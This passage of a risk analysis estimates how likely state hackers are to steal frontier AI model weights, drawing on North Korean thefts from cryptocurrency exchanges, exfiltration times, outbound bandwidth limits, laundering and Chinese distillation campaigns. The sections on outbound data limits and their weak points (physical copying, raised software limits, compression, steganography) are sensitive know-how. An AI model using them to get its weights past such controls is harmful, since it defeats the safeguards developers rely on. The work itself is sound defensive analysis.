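| Twenty largest exchanges, at least $100 million, 2022–2026 | 3 | 100 | 3.4% | 1.1% to 6.8% |
| Minimum of $1 billion | 2 | 100 | 2.5% | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| 2022–2024 only | 0 | 60 | 0.8% | Under 0.01% to 3.2% |
| 2025–2026 only | 3 | 40 | 8.4% | 2.7% to 16.1% |
| Ten largest exchanges | 3 | 50 | 6.8% | 2.1% to 13.1% |
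| Fifty largest exchanges | 5 | 250 | 2.2% | 0.9% to 3.9% |
| Ending the day before the Binance theft | 2 | 96.5 | 2.6% | 0.6% to 5.6% |

For the row on the ten largest, I assume that all three victims were among them. For the row on the fifty largest, I assume that DMM Bitcoin and WazirX were among those fifty.

The choice of period has the largest effect. The estimate from 2025 and 2026 is ten times the estimate from the three years before, though the difference could be luck. If the rate had been constant over all five years, each theft would have had a 40 per cent chance of falling in the last two, and the chance of all three thefts doing so would have been about 6 per cent (0.4 cubed). That is low enough to take a real increase seriously, but it doesn't establish one. The estimate should lean towards 8 per cent if you think the hackers have become better at robbing large exchanges, and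 stay near 3 per cent if you think the earlier exchanges were merely lucky.

Narrowing the population doubles the estimate, but part of that increase is an artefact of keeping all three thefts in the class while removing half of the firms. A class of only the exchanges Binance, Bybit and Bitget would have an even higher rate, but it would be no use for estimating the risk to other firms.

Lowering the minimum theft size is a good way to get more cases, but only if the population expands to include all the firms that hold at least that much. The MSMT's list contains 19 thefts of at least $10 million in 21 months. Dividing them among the same 300 custodians used for thefts of at least $100 million gives a yearly probability of 3.6 per cent, six times the 0.6 per cent for the larger thefts. That figure is too high, because many more firms hold $10 million than hold $100 million. If 1,000 firms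 hold at least $10 million, the probability is 1.1 per cent.

### Counting after the Binance theft

Anyone who draws up a class now already knows about the Binance theft, and this pushes the estimate upwards.

Part of the bias arises because, if analysts look for a base rate whenever a record theft is in the news, the period they count always ends with a theft. If thefts happen at a constant rate, dividing k thefts by the time up to the last one overstates that rate, on average, by a factor of k ÷ (k − 1), which is 1.5 for three thefts. Leaving out the final theft but keeping the time before it removes this bias. For the twenty largest exchanges, that leaves two thefts in 96.5 firm-years, a simple rate of 2.1 per cent a year instead of 3.1. Many Bayesian statisticians would reject the correction because they consider the same thefts over the same period to be the same evidence, whatever made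 the analyst stop counting.

People compare AI developers with cryptocurrency exchanges partly because exchanges suffered the record thefts, so the theft rate at exchanges may overstate the risk to AI developers. Banks, payment companies and firms that issue digital certificates also guard digital assets for a living. No formula corrects for this selection bias, because nobody can say how many other industries the analyst would have considered if their thefts had been larger.

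The Binance theft shouldn't be ignored altogether, since hackers did rob the largest firm in the class, but two checks show how much the estimate depends on it. Ending the count the day before the theft lowers the yearly probability from 3.4 to 2.6 per cent, a smaller change than most others in the table. The second check uses the MSMT's list, which the team published a year before the Binance theft. Among the twenty largest exchanges, it contains one theft of at least $100 million (Bybit) in 35 firm-years, which gives a yearly probability of 4.2 per cent, with an interval from 0.5 to 10.6 per cent. The list has some of the same problem, since Bybit was the record theft at the time, but it suggests that the estimate isn't due to Binance alone.

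The cleanest remedy would be to define the class of firms today and count only later thefts, but it would take several years to produce a useful estimate, and the rate might have changed by then.

### The 57 blocked threats

A yearly theft rate doesn't show how often the hackers tried, but a rare published figure from Binance seems to help. Binance says it stopped 57 separate attempts by North Korean actors in 2026, according to Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). One more succeeded, for a success rate of 1 in 58, or 1.7 per cent. If a firm faces 58 attempts in a year, each with that chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (57 ÷ 58)^58, or about 64 per cent.

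The number 57 has almost no effect on that result. If Binance had blocked nine attempts and missed one, the same calculation would give 65 per cent over ten attempts, and with 999 blocked and one missed, it would give 63 per cent over 1,000. More attempts mean a lower chance of success for each, and the two effects nearly cancel out, so the result depends mostly on the fact that the hackers robbed Binance once in the year under study.

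The calculation also uses only the firm that suffered the largest theft, and only the year of that theft. Suppose each of the twenty largest exchanges faced 58 attempts in 2026. Two of those 1,160 attempts succeeded, at Bitget and Binance. At that rate, a firm that faces 58 attempts has a 9.5 per cent chance of a theft. Two thefts in 20 firm-years give the same figure without any information about attempts.

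Even for Binance alone, one success is too few for a precise estimate. The same kind of interval as before runs from 0.3 to 6.5 per cent for the chance of success per attempt. Over 58 attempts, that gives a yearly probability between 16 and 98 per cent.

These figures also give every attempt the same chance of success, which can't be right. Greig reports that some involved compromised browser extensions or malicious video-conferencing tools. A compromised browser extension on one laptop is hardly comparable with a five-month campaign. For a given average chance of success, at least one attempt is more likely to succeed if the chances are unequal. If 55 of the 58 attempts had no chance and the other three each had a one-in-three chance, the average would still be 1 in 58, but the probability of at least one success would be 70 per cent.

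The attempts also weren't independent, because the intrusion that Binance stopped in June helped the hackers later. A simple count would record a defensive success in June and a failure in October, although both belonged to one campaign.

Dependence between attempts can also make the yearly probability much lower than 64 per cent. If all 58 attempts relied on the same weakness, either all would succeed or none would. The yearly probability would then be 1.7 per cent if there was a 1 in 58 chance that Binance had that weakness.

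Campaigns would be a better unit than attempts, but Binance's total doesn't show whether the 57 blocked attempts came from dozens of separate campaigns or from a few teams that kept trying. The Korea Herald describes them as "suspected" North Korean threats, so some may have come from other hackers. The total also leaves out attempts that failed without Binance noticing, such as a fake recruiter's message that an engineer deleted. The figure is more useful as evidence of persistence, since Binance caught more than one attempt a week.

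### Predicting 2025 and 2026 from earlier years

A method that estimates future risk from past thefts should predict known thefts from earlier ones. Suppose an analyst had used only thefts through the end of 2024 to forecast the next two years.

Chainalysis offers two years of comparable data on the total number of thefts. It counted 20 North Korean thefts worth $660.5 million in 2023 and 47 worth $1.34 billion in 2024, according to Economy Middle East. The forecast for large thefts uses the four from 2022 to 2024 that clearly qualify. The ranges are 90 per cent prediction intervals, which include uncertainty about the rate.

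| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All thefts in 2025 | 34 (22 to 46) | About 12 |
| All thefts in 2026 | 34 (22 to 46) | About 35 to 40 by 29 October |
| Thefts of at least $100 million, 2025 and 2026 together | 3 (0 to 7) | 5 |
| Thefts of at least $100 million from the twenty largest exchanges, 2025 and 2026 together | 0.3 (0 to 2) | 3 |
| Value stolen in 2025 | $1.0 billion | $2.02 billion |
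| Value stolen in 2026 | $1.0 billion | At least $6.5 billion |

The forecast for all thefts failed in 2025 and did reasonably well in 2026. Thefts come in bursts, but the method assumes a constant rate. The data already showed 20 thefts in one year and 47 in the next, which would be very rare at a constant rate of about 34 a year, so the analyst should have used a wider range from the start.

Some of the variation may also come from how hacks are counted. Fortune (2023) reported that TRM Labs had counted 30 North Korean hacks by mid-August 2023, while Chainalysis found 20 in the whole year. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive* put North Korea's share of 2024 losses at about 35 per cent, but TRM's 2026 article puts it at 39 per cent, possibly because analysts kept attributing old thefts to North Korea. If so, counts for the most recent year will usually be too low when first published.

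Large thefts were much easier to predict. The forecast was three and the hackers carried out five, well within the range. Adding the three doubtful thefts from before 2025 would have raised the forecast to five. The count of large thefts is consistent with TRM Labs' argument in its 2026 article that the best North Korean teams had kept to a small number of targeted operations each year, and that the change was in how sophisticated the operations were.

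The forecast was less accurate for the size of the thefts. The average North Korean theft was about $30 million in 2023 and 2024, but around $170 million in 2025 and $186 million in 2026. Almost all of the error comes from the Bybit and Binance thefts. Without Bybit, the 2025 average drops to about $50 million, and without Binance, the 2026 average is close to the forecast.

The estimated chance of a theft as large as Binance's depends on the curve fitted to the earlier thefts. One candidate is a power law, in which each doubling in size cuts the number of thefts at least that large by the same proportion. Fitted to Ronin, Harmony, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, it gives a 5 per cent chance that at least one of five later thefts would reach $6.34 billion. Another common choice is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. Fitted to the same four thefts, it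 gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Both curves describe the four thefts tolerably well, and four is far too few to choose between them.

The forecast for the twenty largest exchanges is the failure that matters most for model weights. None of them had suffered a qualifying theft in the 60 firm-years to the end of 2024, so the method gave each a yearly probability of 0.8 per cent. That implied about a 2 per cent chance of three or more thefts across the group in the next two years, and three happened. If the HTX/Heco theft belongs in the class, the group had one earlier theft and the chance rises to about 12 per cent. The hackers carried out roughly the expected number of large thefts, but the victims were much larger firms than before.

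Frontier AI developers now have a record much like that of the largest exchanges at the end of 2024. No theft of their weights by a state has been publicly confirmed, but the record covers only a few firm-years, even fewer than for the exchanges, because there are fewer than twenty such developers. Putting their risk below 1 per cent because nothing has happened yet would repeat the reasoning that failed for the exchanges.

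## Adjusting for the asset: how stolen weights differ from stolen coins

The yearly risk of 3.4 per cent for the largest exchanges is based on three thefts, from Bybit, Bitget and Binance. In all three, the hackers got the company's approval process to authorise what they wanted, so they did not need to take a private key.

The closest parallel at an AI developer is misuse of a running model. The servers that run a model answer requests from any account with the right permissions, much as Binance's signing service authorised transfers for the hackers' container. Someone with a stolen login could use the model without copying it, but only until the developer closed the account. Weights are more like the private key, since a thief with a copy no longer needs the owner's systems.

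The three thefts are therefore evidence of how often hackers gain powerful access inside a rich firm. They provide no evidence of how often hackers with that access can also get a very large file out. An estimate for weights needs both:

yearly probability of weight theft = yearly probability of gaining access to the weights × chance of then getting a copy out

If thieves gained access to AI developers' weights at the exchanges' rate of 3.4 per cent, and half of those with access got the file out, the rate of weight theft would be 1.7 per cent. The half is made up, and a real figure would depend on the size of the file and the developer's network.

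Coin thieves can also practise. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the Binance hackers prepared on public blockchains for about 37 hours. They rehearsed taking over an Ethereum wallet on three wallets of their own. The last rehearsal was about four hours before the theft and used the same code. Ethereum works the same way for everyone, so a method that works on a test wallet will probably work on Binance's. A weight thief can't rehearse on a developer's private network without being inside it, and each test there risks detection. This lowers the odds of weight theft a little.

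### Size and time to remove

A private key for bitcoin or ether is 32 bytes long, short enough to copy out by hand. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up a terabyte at one byte each, which is about 31 billion times as large. The leading developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, but a trillion is a realistic round number. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has about that many.

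Transferring coins takes only a tiny message, whether it moves $5 or $5 billion. Binance's largest Ethereum hot wallet held 64 different assets, so emptying it by ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures. The hackers instead tried to get the wallet to accept one permission for their program. Each permission was valid only at a particular point in the wallet's sequence of transactions, and the wallet was too busy for them to predict which point would come next. Donnelly reports that they got Binance's systems to sign 50 versions. One matched the next point in the sequence, and a single transaction then moved about $2.53 billion.

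A thief may be able to start copying a model with one command, but every byte still has to travel. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing that by the speed of the connection gives the time:

| Outbound speed available to the thief | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
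| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

The size of model weights alone gives little protection against theft. Data centres commonly have connections of 10 gigabits a second or more, and at that speed copying the weights would take less than the roughly 20 minutes in which most of the Binance money left.

The Binance hackers were inside for at least four weeks before they struck. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could copy about 0.3 terabytes in that time, or 30 per cent of the model. That part would be nearly useless without the rest, whereas even a small share of an exchange's coins is worth stealing. TraderTraitor sometimes waits six months or more before stealing, which would be long enough to copy the whole file if nobody noticed.

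Thieves can also shrink the file first. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve all the times in the table, usually with some loss of quality. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how much compression could help a thief, but still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

### Limits on outbound data

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Unlike most defences, a limit on outbound data therefore doesn't require anticipating how an attacker will get in.

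Developers sell what their models write, so any limit on outgoing data has to let a lot through. Suppose a data centre produces a million tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes each, or 32 megabits a second. If the limit were set at exactly that rate, a thief who used all of it could copy a terabyte in about three days, but customers would notice because they would get no answers. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the limit might escape notice but would need about 290 days.

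Text compresses well, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that weights generally compress less. A developer could therefore compress its answers before sending them and reduce the limit on outgoing data. If the answers and the limit both shrank to a tenth of their size, the thief using 1 per cent of the limit would need almost eight years. For the most capable models, the paper also suggests a more drastic arrangement, in which a weaker model writes the full text for the customer and the strong model only answers its very short questions.

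The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware to enforce the limit on outgoing data, so that it holds even if nobody detects an attempted theft. Developers would set the limit according to the size of the model. They would also reduce the amount of data that needs to leave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, and would watch for steganography, the hiding of stolen data inside output that looks normal.

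*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that limits outbound data. Anthropic called its limits preliminary when it announced them in May 2025 and didn't give a speed. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research systems could connect only to approved internet addresses, which restricts where data can go but not how much. Without a published speed, an outsider can't tell which row of the table applies to a given developer.

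A limit also protects only the route it covers. Someone with physical access to the servers could avoid the network by copying the weights to a terabyte drive that fits in a pocket. Developers copy weights between their own data centres and to cloud providers over fast connections, and a strict limit at one site does not protect a copy at another. If the limit is only a software setting, a thief with the right engineer's account might raise it.

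The size of the weights therefore lowers the odds of theft, but the reduction could be close to nothing or very large. An estimator who knows nothing about a developer's limits on outbound data shouldn't assume a large reduction. Assuming one is much easier to justify if the developer's hardware limits every route out to about 1 megabit a second. Neither Bybit nor Binance had any comparable protection, because a coin transfer is too quick to interrupt.

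### What a thief needs to run the model

Stolen coins are already a form of money, although a thief has to launder them. Stolen weights do nothing until someone loads them onto accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

Running one copy of the model takes modest hardware. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds about 2.3 terabytes, enough for a one-terabyte model and the working memory it needs to answer requests. Eight of the older H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would be just enough. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Renting eight accelerators at an assumed $3 an hour each would cost about $210,000 a year.

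The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that each of its eight-accelerator servers produced an average of about 14,800 tokens a second from a model with 671 billion parameters. At $24 an hour per server, that is about 45 cents per million tokens, less than a tenth of the ceiling RAND gave in 2024. A thief would probably pay more, because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at running models efficiently and spread the model over many servers at once. Serving millions of people would take thousands of accelerators, but a state that wanted the model for a few hundred hackers or weapons researchers would need far fewer.

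The thief also needs software to run the model, and people who understand it. Free programs such as vLLM run many published models, and a small team of experienced engineers could probably adapt one to an unpublished design. Stealing the developer's own serving code as well would make this easier. That code is tiny compared with the weights, so a limit on outbound data set to stop a terabyte from leaving wouldn't stop it.

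These requirements make theft less likely by a poor or isolated attacker, who may find accelerators harder to get than the weights, but they make almost no difference to a state that already has data centres and AI engineers.

### How quickly the model is overtaken

A stolen bitcoin is worth the same as any other bitcoin, less the cost of laundering it, but a stolen model loses its advantage as other models catch up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download from July 2024, roughly matched the original GPT-4 about 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

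Suppose a thief starts copying a model on the day of its release, and a free model of similar quality appears four months later. At 100 megabits a second, the thief gets almost the whole four months of advantage. At 1 megabit a second, copying takes three months, which leaves one month of advantage. A bandwidth limit can therefore make a theft pointless without preventing it. Weights stolen before release would be worth more, because developers sometimes use a model internally for months before they sell it.

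Fast progress probably lowers the odds of theft somewhat, since an attacker may prefer to wait for a free model. But a thief with lasting access could copy each new model in turn. And a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its developer has released the next version, and the thief's copy won't have any safeguards that depended on the developer's servers.

### Freezing and laundering

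The stablecoin issuer Tether froze 971.1 million of its dollar tokens 37 minutes after the largest transfer in the Binance theft, and Circle, another issuer, froze 823 million of its own three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Constantin reports that about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of what Binance says it lost, had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, credits US authorities with freezing more than $2.7 billion. The two figures almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

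Roberts subtracts the frozen stablecoins to get a net loss of about $3.8 billion, but frozen money hasn't necessarily been returned, and Binance hasn't confirmed how much it has got back. Walker (2026), writing for Radar Digital, cites an independent investigator's estimate that only $32 million has been recovered, about 0.5 per cent of the total. Even that sum is in a protected wallet, and the group that governs the Arbitrum blockchain must decide whether to release it.

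Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether directly, because neither has an issuer, but the thief still has to move them. On 20 November Elliptic counted $2.35 billion in addresses linked to the theft. According to Walker's summary of Elliptic's findings, between 17 and 20 November the thief emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, which held about $860 million, and sent most of it to new addresses. About $70 million of that became bitcoin. By then, at least $149 million in bitcoin had gone through coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's payments so that outsiders can't easily match senders with recipients. Elliptic found few signs that any of the money had been converted to cash.

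The Bybit thieves took ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. By 20 March 2025, 27 days after the theft, they had converted 86.29 per cent of it into bitcoin, according to Bybit's chief executive, whom the Wilson Center cites. The Wilson Center identifies three points at which investigators might still have frozen the money: when the thieves exchanged it for bitcoin, exchanged it for a stablecoin, or cashed out through an exchange. It expected laundering costs and seizures to leave North Korea with far less than $1.5 billion.

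None of this has an equivalent for weights. A copied file has no issuer, and the thief doesn't have to pass it through an exchange to use it. A developer might hide a watermark in the weights to help identify a stolen copy, but proving the theft doesn't disable the model. A court order to delete the copy would matter if the thief were a business in a friendly country, but not much if it were a foreign intelligence service, which could also easily make another copy.

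Nobody can freeze stolen weights, which should raise the estimated odds of theft only slightly but the estimated damage much more. Fear of freezing evidently didn't deter the Binance hackers, who took billions in stablecoins and gave up about 12 per cent of the value of one batch to swap it for ether quickly. Binance had replaced all the affected assets by 13 November, from its own money and its reserve funds, so its customers' balances were intact two weeks after the largest theft in history. An AI developer whose weights were stolen couldn't spend money to become the model's only holder again.

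### Noticing the theft

Stolen coins are missing from the victim's wallet, so sooner or later a customer can't withdraw money, as happened at Ronin after six days. Anyone can also look up the transfers. When someone copies a model, the developer still has every file and its service runs as usual. Any evidence is in network logs, which hackers can destroy, as the Binance hackers did.

This affects the odds of theft in two opposite ways. The defender has the advantage while the thief is copying the weights. Binance's security team had about 20 minutes to save most of the money, but a thief limited to 100 megabits a second needs 22 hours to copy the weights, which gives the developer more time to notice the unusual traffic and cut it off. Once the copy is complete, the thief has the advantage and can keep their access for as long as nobody notices. Quiet thefts are also harder to punish. Over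 several years, silence probably raises the odds of theft at a developer with poor monitoring and may lower them at one that watches its outbound traffic closely.

The harm is worse in either case if nobody discovers the theft. A developer that knows someone has stolen its dangerous model can warn governments and the likely targets, and can stop assuming that its own safeguards control who uses the model.

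AI developers' own record is also weaker evidence because thefts of weights may never become public. Suppose five developers have each been exposed for four years, or 20 firm-years in total, with no publicly confirmed theft of weights by a state. Compare two possible rates, one theft in 50 firm-years and one in five. If every theft became public, a record with no thefts would be about 37 times as likely at the lower rate, which would be strong evidence for the lower rate. If only one theft in ten became public, the same record would be just 1.4 times as likely at the lower rate. Unreported thefts would barely affect the same comparison for large exchanges, because a theft of $100 million in customers' coins is hard to hide.

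## Adjusting for the number of attempts: who wants weights and what else they could do

An AI developer with the same defences as a large exchange would have the same risk of theft only if capable attackers targeted it as often. The yearly risk of 3.4 per cent comes from exchanges that North Korea's hackers attack persistently. If each campaign has the same chance of success, a developer facing a tenth as many campaigns has a yearly risk of about 0.3 per cent, and one facing three times as many has a risk of about 10 per cent. There seems to be no public count of campaigns aimed at model weights, so an estimate of their number has to start from who wants weights and how else they could get what they want.

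An attempt also has to mean the same thing for both kinds of firm. In October 2024 an applicant calling himself "Steven Smith" sought a software engineering job at Kraken, an American exchange. According to Fortune (2025), the hiring team matched his email address to a list of suspected hackers, and Kraken's chief security officer investigated him further to learn how North Korean infiltrators operate. AI companies get such applicants too. *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025) linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first job interviews at more than 5,000 companies. Interviews at AI companies had risen markedly since mid-2023, but Conant and Tilley think the applicants were probably just following the growth in AI jobs.

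The identity company Okta describes espionage as an outlier in North Korean schemes that use false job applications, so such an application shouldn't normally count as a campaign to steal weights. The infected Axios package that reached OpenAI shouldn't count either, since OpenAI was one of many organisations affected, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*.

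### What North Korea would gain from a frontier model

North Korea steals cryptocurrency because sanctions block most of its legal ways to earn hard currency. Its cyber units answer for how much they bring in, according to cyberwarrior76 in *The Offline Turn*, a newsletter on North Korean hackers' use of AI. Stolen weights would bring in no money until someone used or sold them.

Recorded Future argued in April 2026 that being able to use model weights would be reason enough for North Korea to steal them. Robbing an exchange takes a lot of labour, from inventing fake developers to laundering the proceeds, and a model could do part of it. North Korea stole about $2 billion in 2025, so if a model raised productivity by 20 to 30 per cent and thefts grew in proportion, it would bring in an extra $400 million to $600 million a year. RAND puts the cost of a standard operation by a leading state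 at up to $10 million. Even with a 5 per cent chance of success, a $10 million operation would be worth trying, because its expected return would be $20 million to $30 million in the first year.

But this calculation overstates the value of the theft, because the hackers could get much of the gain from models they already have. Suppose a free model makes them 20 per cent more productive and a stolen one 25 per cent. The theft is then worth only the extra 5 percentage points, or about $100 million a year, and a 5 per cent chance of that is worth $5 million, half of what the operation costs. Recorded Future accepts that any comparable model would do. Its argument is therefore a good reason to expect North Korea to want capable AI, but a much weaker one to expect it to steal weights.

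Income also probably wouldn't rise in line with productivity. Most of the money comes from a few enormous thefts, and hackers who work 30 per cent faster may only manage more of the smaller, $8 million thefts. They may also be unable to launder the money any faster.

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky, another group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, was running language models on a server that it also used to control its malware. Genians found traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three free programs for running models locally. Ollama had created key files that appear only when someone first starts the program, so Kimsuky had started it at least once. GPT4All had a database for answering questions based on the user's own documents, which could include stolen ones.

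Kimsuky was still learning to use AI models. Its operators had saved Korean blog tutorials on running them, and Genians found no sign that they had trained or adapted one themselves. Many of their searches were about earning foreign currency, including one for where to find people who use bitcoin. The findings come from a single company, and cyberwarrior76 considers them credible but uncorroborated.

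When Kimsuky runs a model on its own server, no outside company can log its questions, refuse them or close its account. cyberwarrior76 interprets the local models as a response to AI companies closing thousands of accounts linked to North Korea. That may be part of the reason, but Kimsuky was still using commercial services. One operator wrote a question in Korean about turning off a reporting feature in Microsoft's security software, translated it with Google and pasted the English version into ChatGPT.

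Stolen weights would give Kimsuky the same privacy with a better model. For now, free models seem to meet its needs, and people working from beginners' tutorials would struggle to run a stolen frontier model. Another North Korean team might manage it, such as Research Center 227, an AI research unit that reportedly opened in March 2025 and has about ninety specialists. But cyberwarrior76 knows of no public evidence connecting the center's work to any particular attack.

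North Korea's strongest reason to want a frontier model is that the best ones can find unknown security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies so they could improve their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Hackers with such a model might get into exchanges that have learned to recognise fake recruiters. But fake recruiters and tampered downloads were still enough to rob Binance in October, so North Korea has little immediate need for a better method.

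### China's stronger reasons

China could do more with stolen weights than North Korea could. It already has the data centres and engineers to run them. Its companies could study the weights to improve their own models, and its intelligence services could use the model without revealing their questions to an American company.

Public evidence shows that people in China want American AI technology. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential technical files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files didn't contain weights, and the conviction doesn't establish that the Chinese government directed the theft.

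Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, has also shown interest in particular models. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). An agency that fears a model has a reason to want a copy, if only to test its own country's systems. But Chen was writing about AI risks in general, put threats to political security first, and didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China.

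American security experts tend to treat China as the most likely thief. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, uses China as the example of an attacker the two companies must be able to withstand. After some hobbyists got access to Mythos, David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have breached it. He inferred this from how easily the hobbyists got in, and gave no evidence of a Chinese operation.

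None of this is a confirmed attempt to steal weights. But China could probably make many attempts, because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 level. The number of operations it aims at AI developers therefore depends mostly on how much it wants weights, given that it has other ways to get similar capabilities. Other states with strong intelligence services have some of the same reasons to want weights, but there is much less public evidence about their interest.

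### Cheaper ways to get the same capability

The easiest alternative to theft is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The user can run it privately and remove its safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that Chinese open-weight models are helping China close the gap with the United States. Stealing an American model would mainly save China those months of waiting. That could matter a lot if the newest models can do something important that older ones can't, such as finding serious security flaws.

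Someone who needs the newest model can often pay to use it. American developers don't sell to users in China, but grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations" pass requests through other accounts. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes these resellers and reports that Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. One of the companies, MiniMax, used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software work.

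Even a model that isn't on sale may be available through a contractor. A small group in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, one member worked for a contractor with access to Anthropic's systems, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's past practices. It had learned about these practices from data that other hackers took from Mercor, an AI training start-up. When Bloomberg reported the case later that month, the group was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the intrusion affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

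Although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article calls this a leak, nobody is known to have copied the weights. Still, if hobbyists could get in with one contractor's access and a good guess, a state probably could too. Lindner pointed out that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. A state that only wanted the model's help for a few weeks would have little reason to try to steal its weights, which is much harder.

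When an intelligence service uses paid or borrowed access, the developer can read its requests. An agency that asked Mythos to look for flaws in a particular power company's software might reveal its target to Anthropic. The developer could also refuse the request or close the account. States therefore have most reason to steal weights when they need secrecy or lasting access, and when no open-weight model is good enough.

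### Two readings of distillation

In distillation, a company sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This copies some of the strong model's abilities without taking its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models, but American developers' terms of use forbid distillation by rivals.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, and they call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. When a developer blocked one route to its model, the companies' systems automatically switched to another. The agencies say distillation made the companies' models much quicker and cheaper to develop.

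The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was released until August or September. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the mismatch. The error, if it is one, makes the list less reliable but doesn't refute the broader accusation.

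It is also unclear how far the Chinese government was involved. The agencies say it was "likely" aware of the distillation, which is weaker than saying it ordered the distillation. In April a White House memo had blamed "mostly China-based" actors. The news site Axios called them "China-backed" in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but a company can be based in China without acting for the state.

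One reading of these campaigns is that distillation is a substitute for theft, so more distillation means fewer attempts to steal weights. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, a small fraction of RAND's figure of $10 million for a state operation. A company that can buy much of what it wants at that price has less reason to ask an intelligence service for the weights, and the service can spend its time on something else.

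Distillation can also be read as proof of how badly Chinese companies want American models. They evade bans, hide behind resellers and switch routes when blocked, so they might try to get the weights if developers closed every route to distillation. If distillation really is the core of their work, they couldn't easily do without it.

The two readings are compatible, because cheap distillation can keep the number of thefts low today while the demand behind it makes theft more likely if access closes. The agencies want developers to detect distillers and subtly alter the answers they get, which would make distillation less useful. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plan will worry Chinese developers much. If Uren is right, access will stay open enough for distillation to remain easier than theft.

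However, outsiders cannot distil a model that its developer uses only internally, and distilling one that only 40 companies can use is much harder. A state should therefore be most eager to steal the weights of the models that developers restrict most, which may also be the most dangerous. An estimator should use a higher attempt rate for a developer that holds back its best models than for one that sells them soon after training.

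Companies blocked from distilling a model might not turn to theft. A company can distil a model with a few engineers and a credit card, but stealing weights from a well-defended developer may take a state's help. The state would have to think the weights were worth more than anything else its hackers could steal, and worth the diplomatic trouble if it got caught.

### Ransom, sale and sabotage

A thief could also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. Conant and Tilley cite reports of data theft and extortion against companies that had unknowingly hired North Korean workers and then tried to dismiss them. The threat would be powerful because the developer could never recall the weights once they were public. But the developer couldn't be sure that the thief had deleted every copy, and paying North Korea would break American sanctions. The largest ransom payment that Chainalysis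 had recorded by mid-2024 was $75 million, about 5 per cent of what the Bybit hackers took, so robbing another exchange looks more profitable for North Korea.

Selling the weights would be difficult too. The buyer would need the skills and hardware to run them, and the companies best able to do that can already distil the model cheaply. The seller could also keep a copy and sell it again, so no buyer could be sure of being the only one. A single wealthy buyer who ordered the theft in advance would solve some of these problems. North Korea's hackers already work with Chinese-language laundering services, but there is no public sign that those contacts extend to AI companies.

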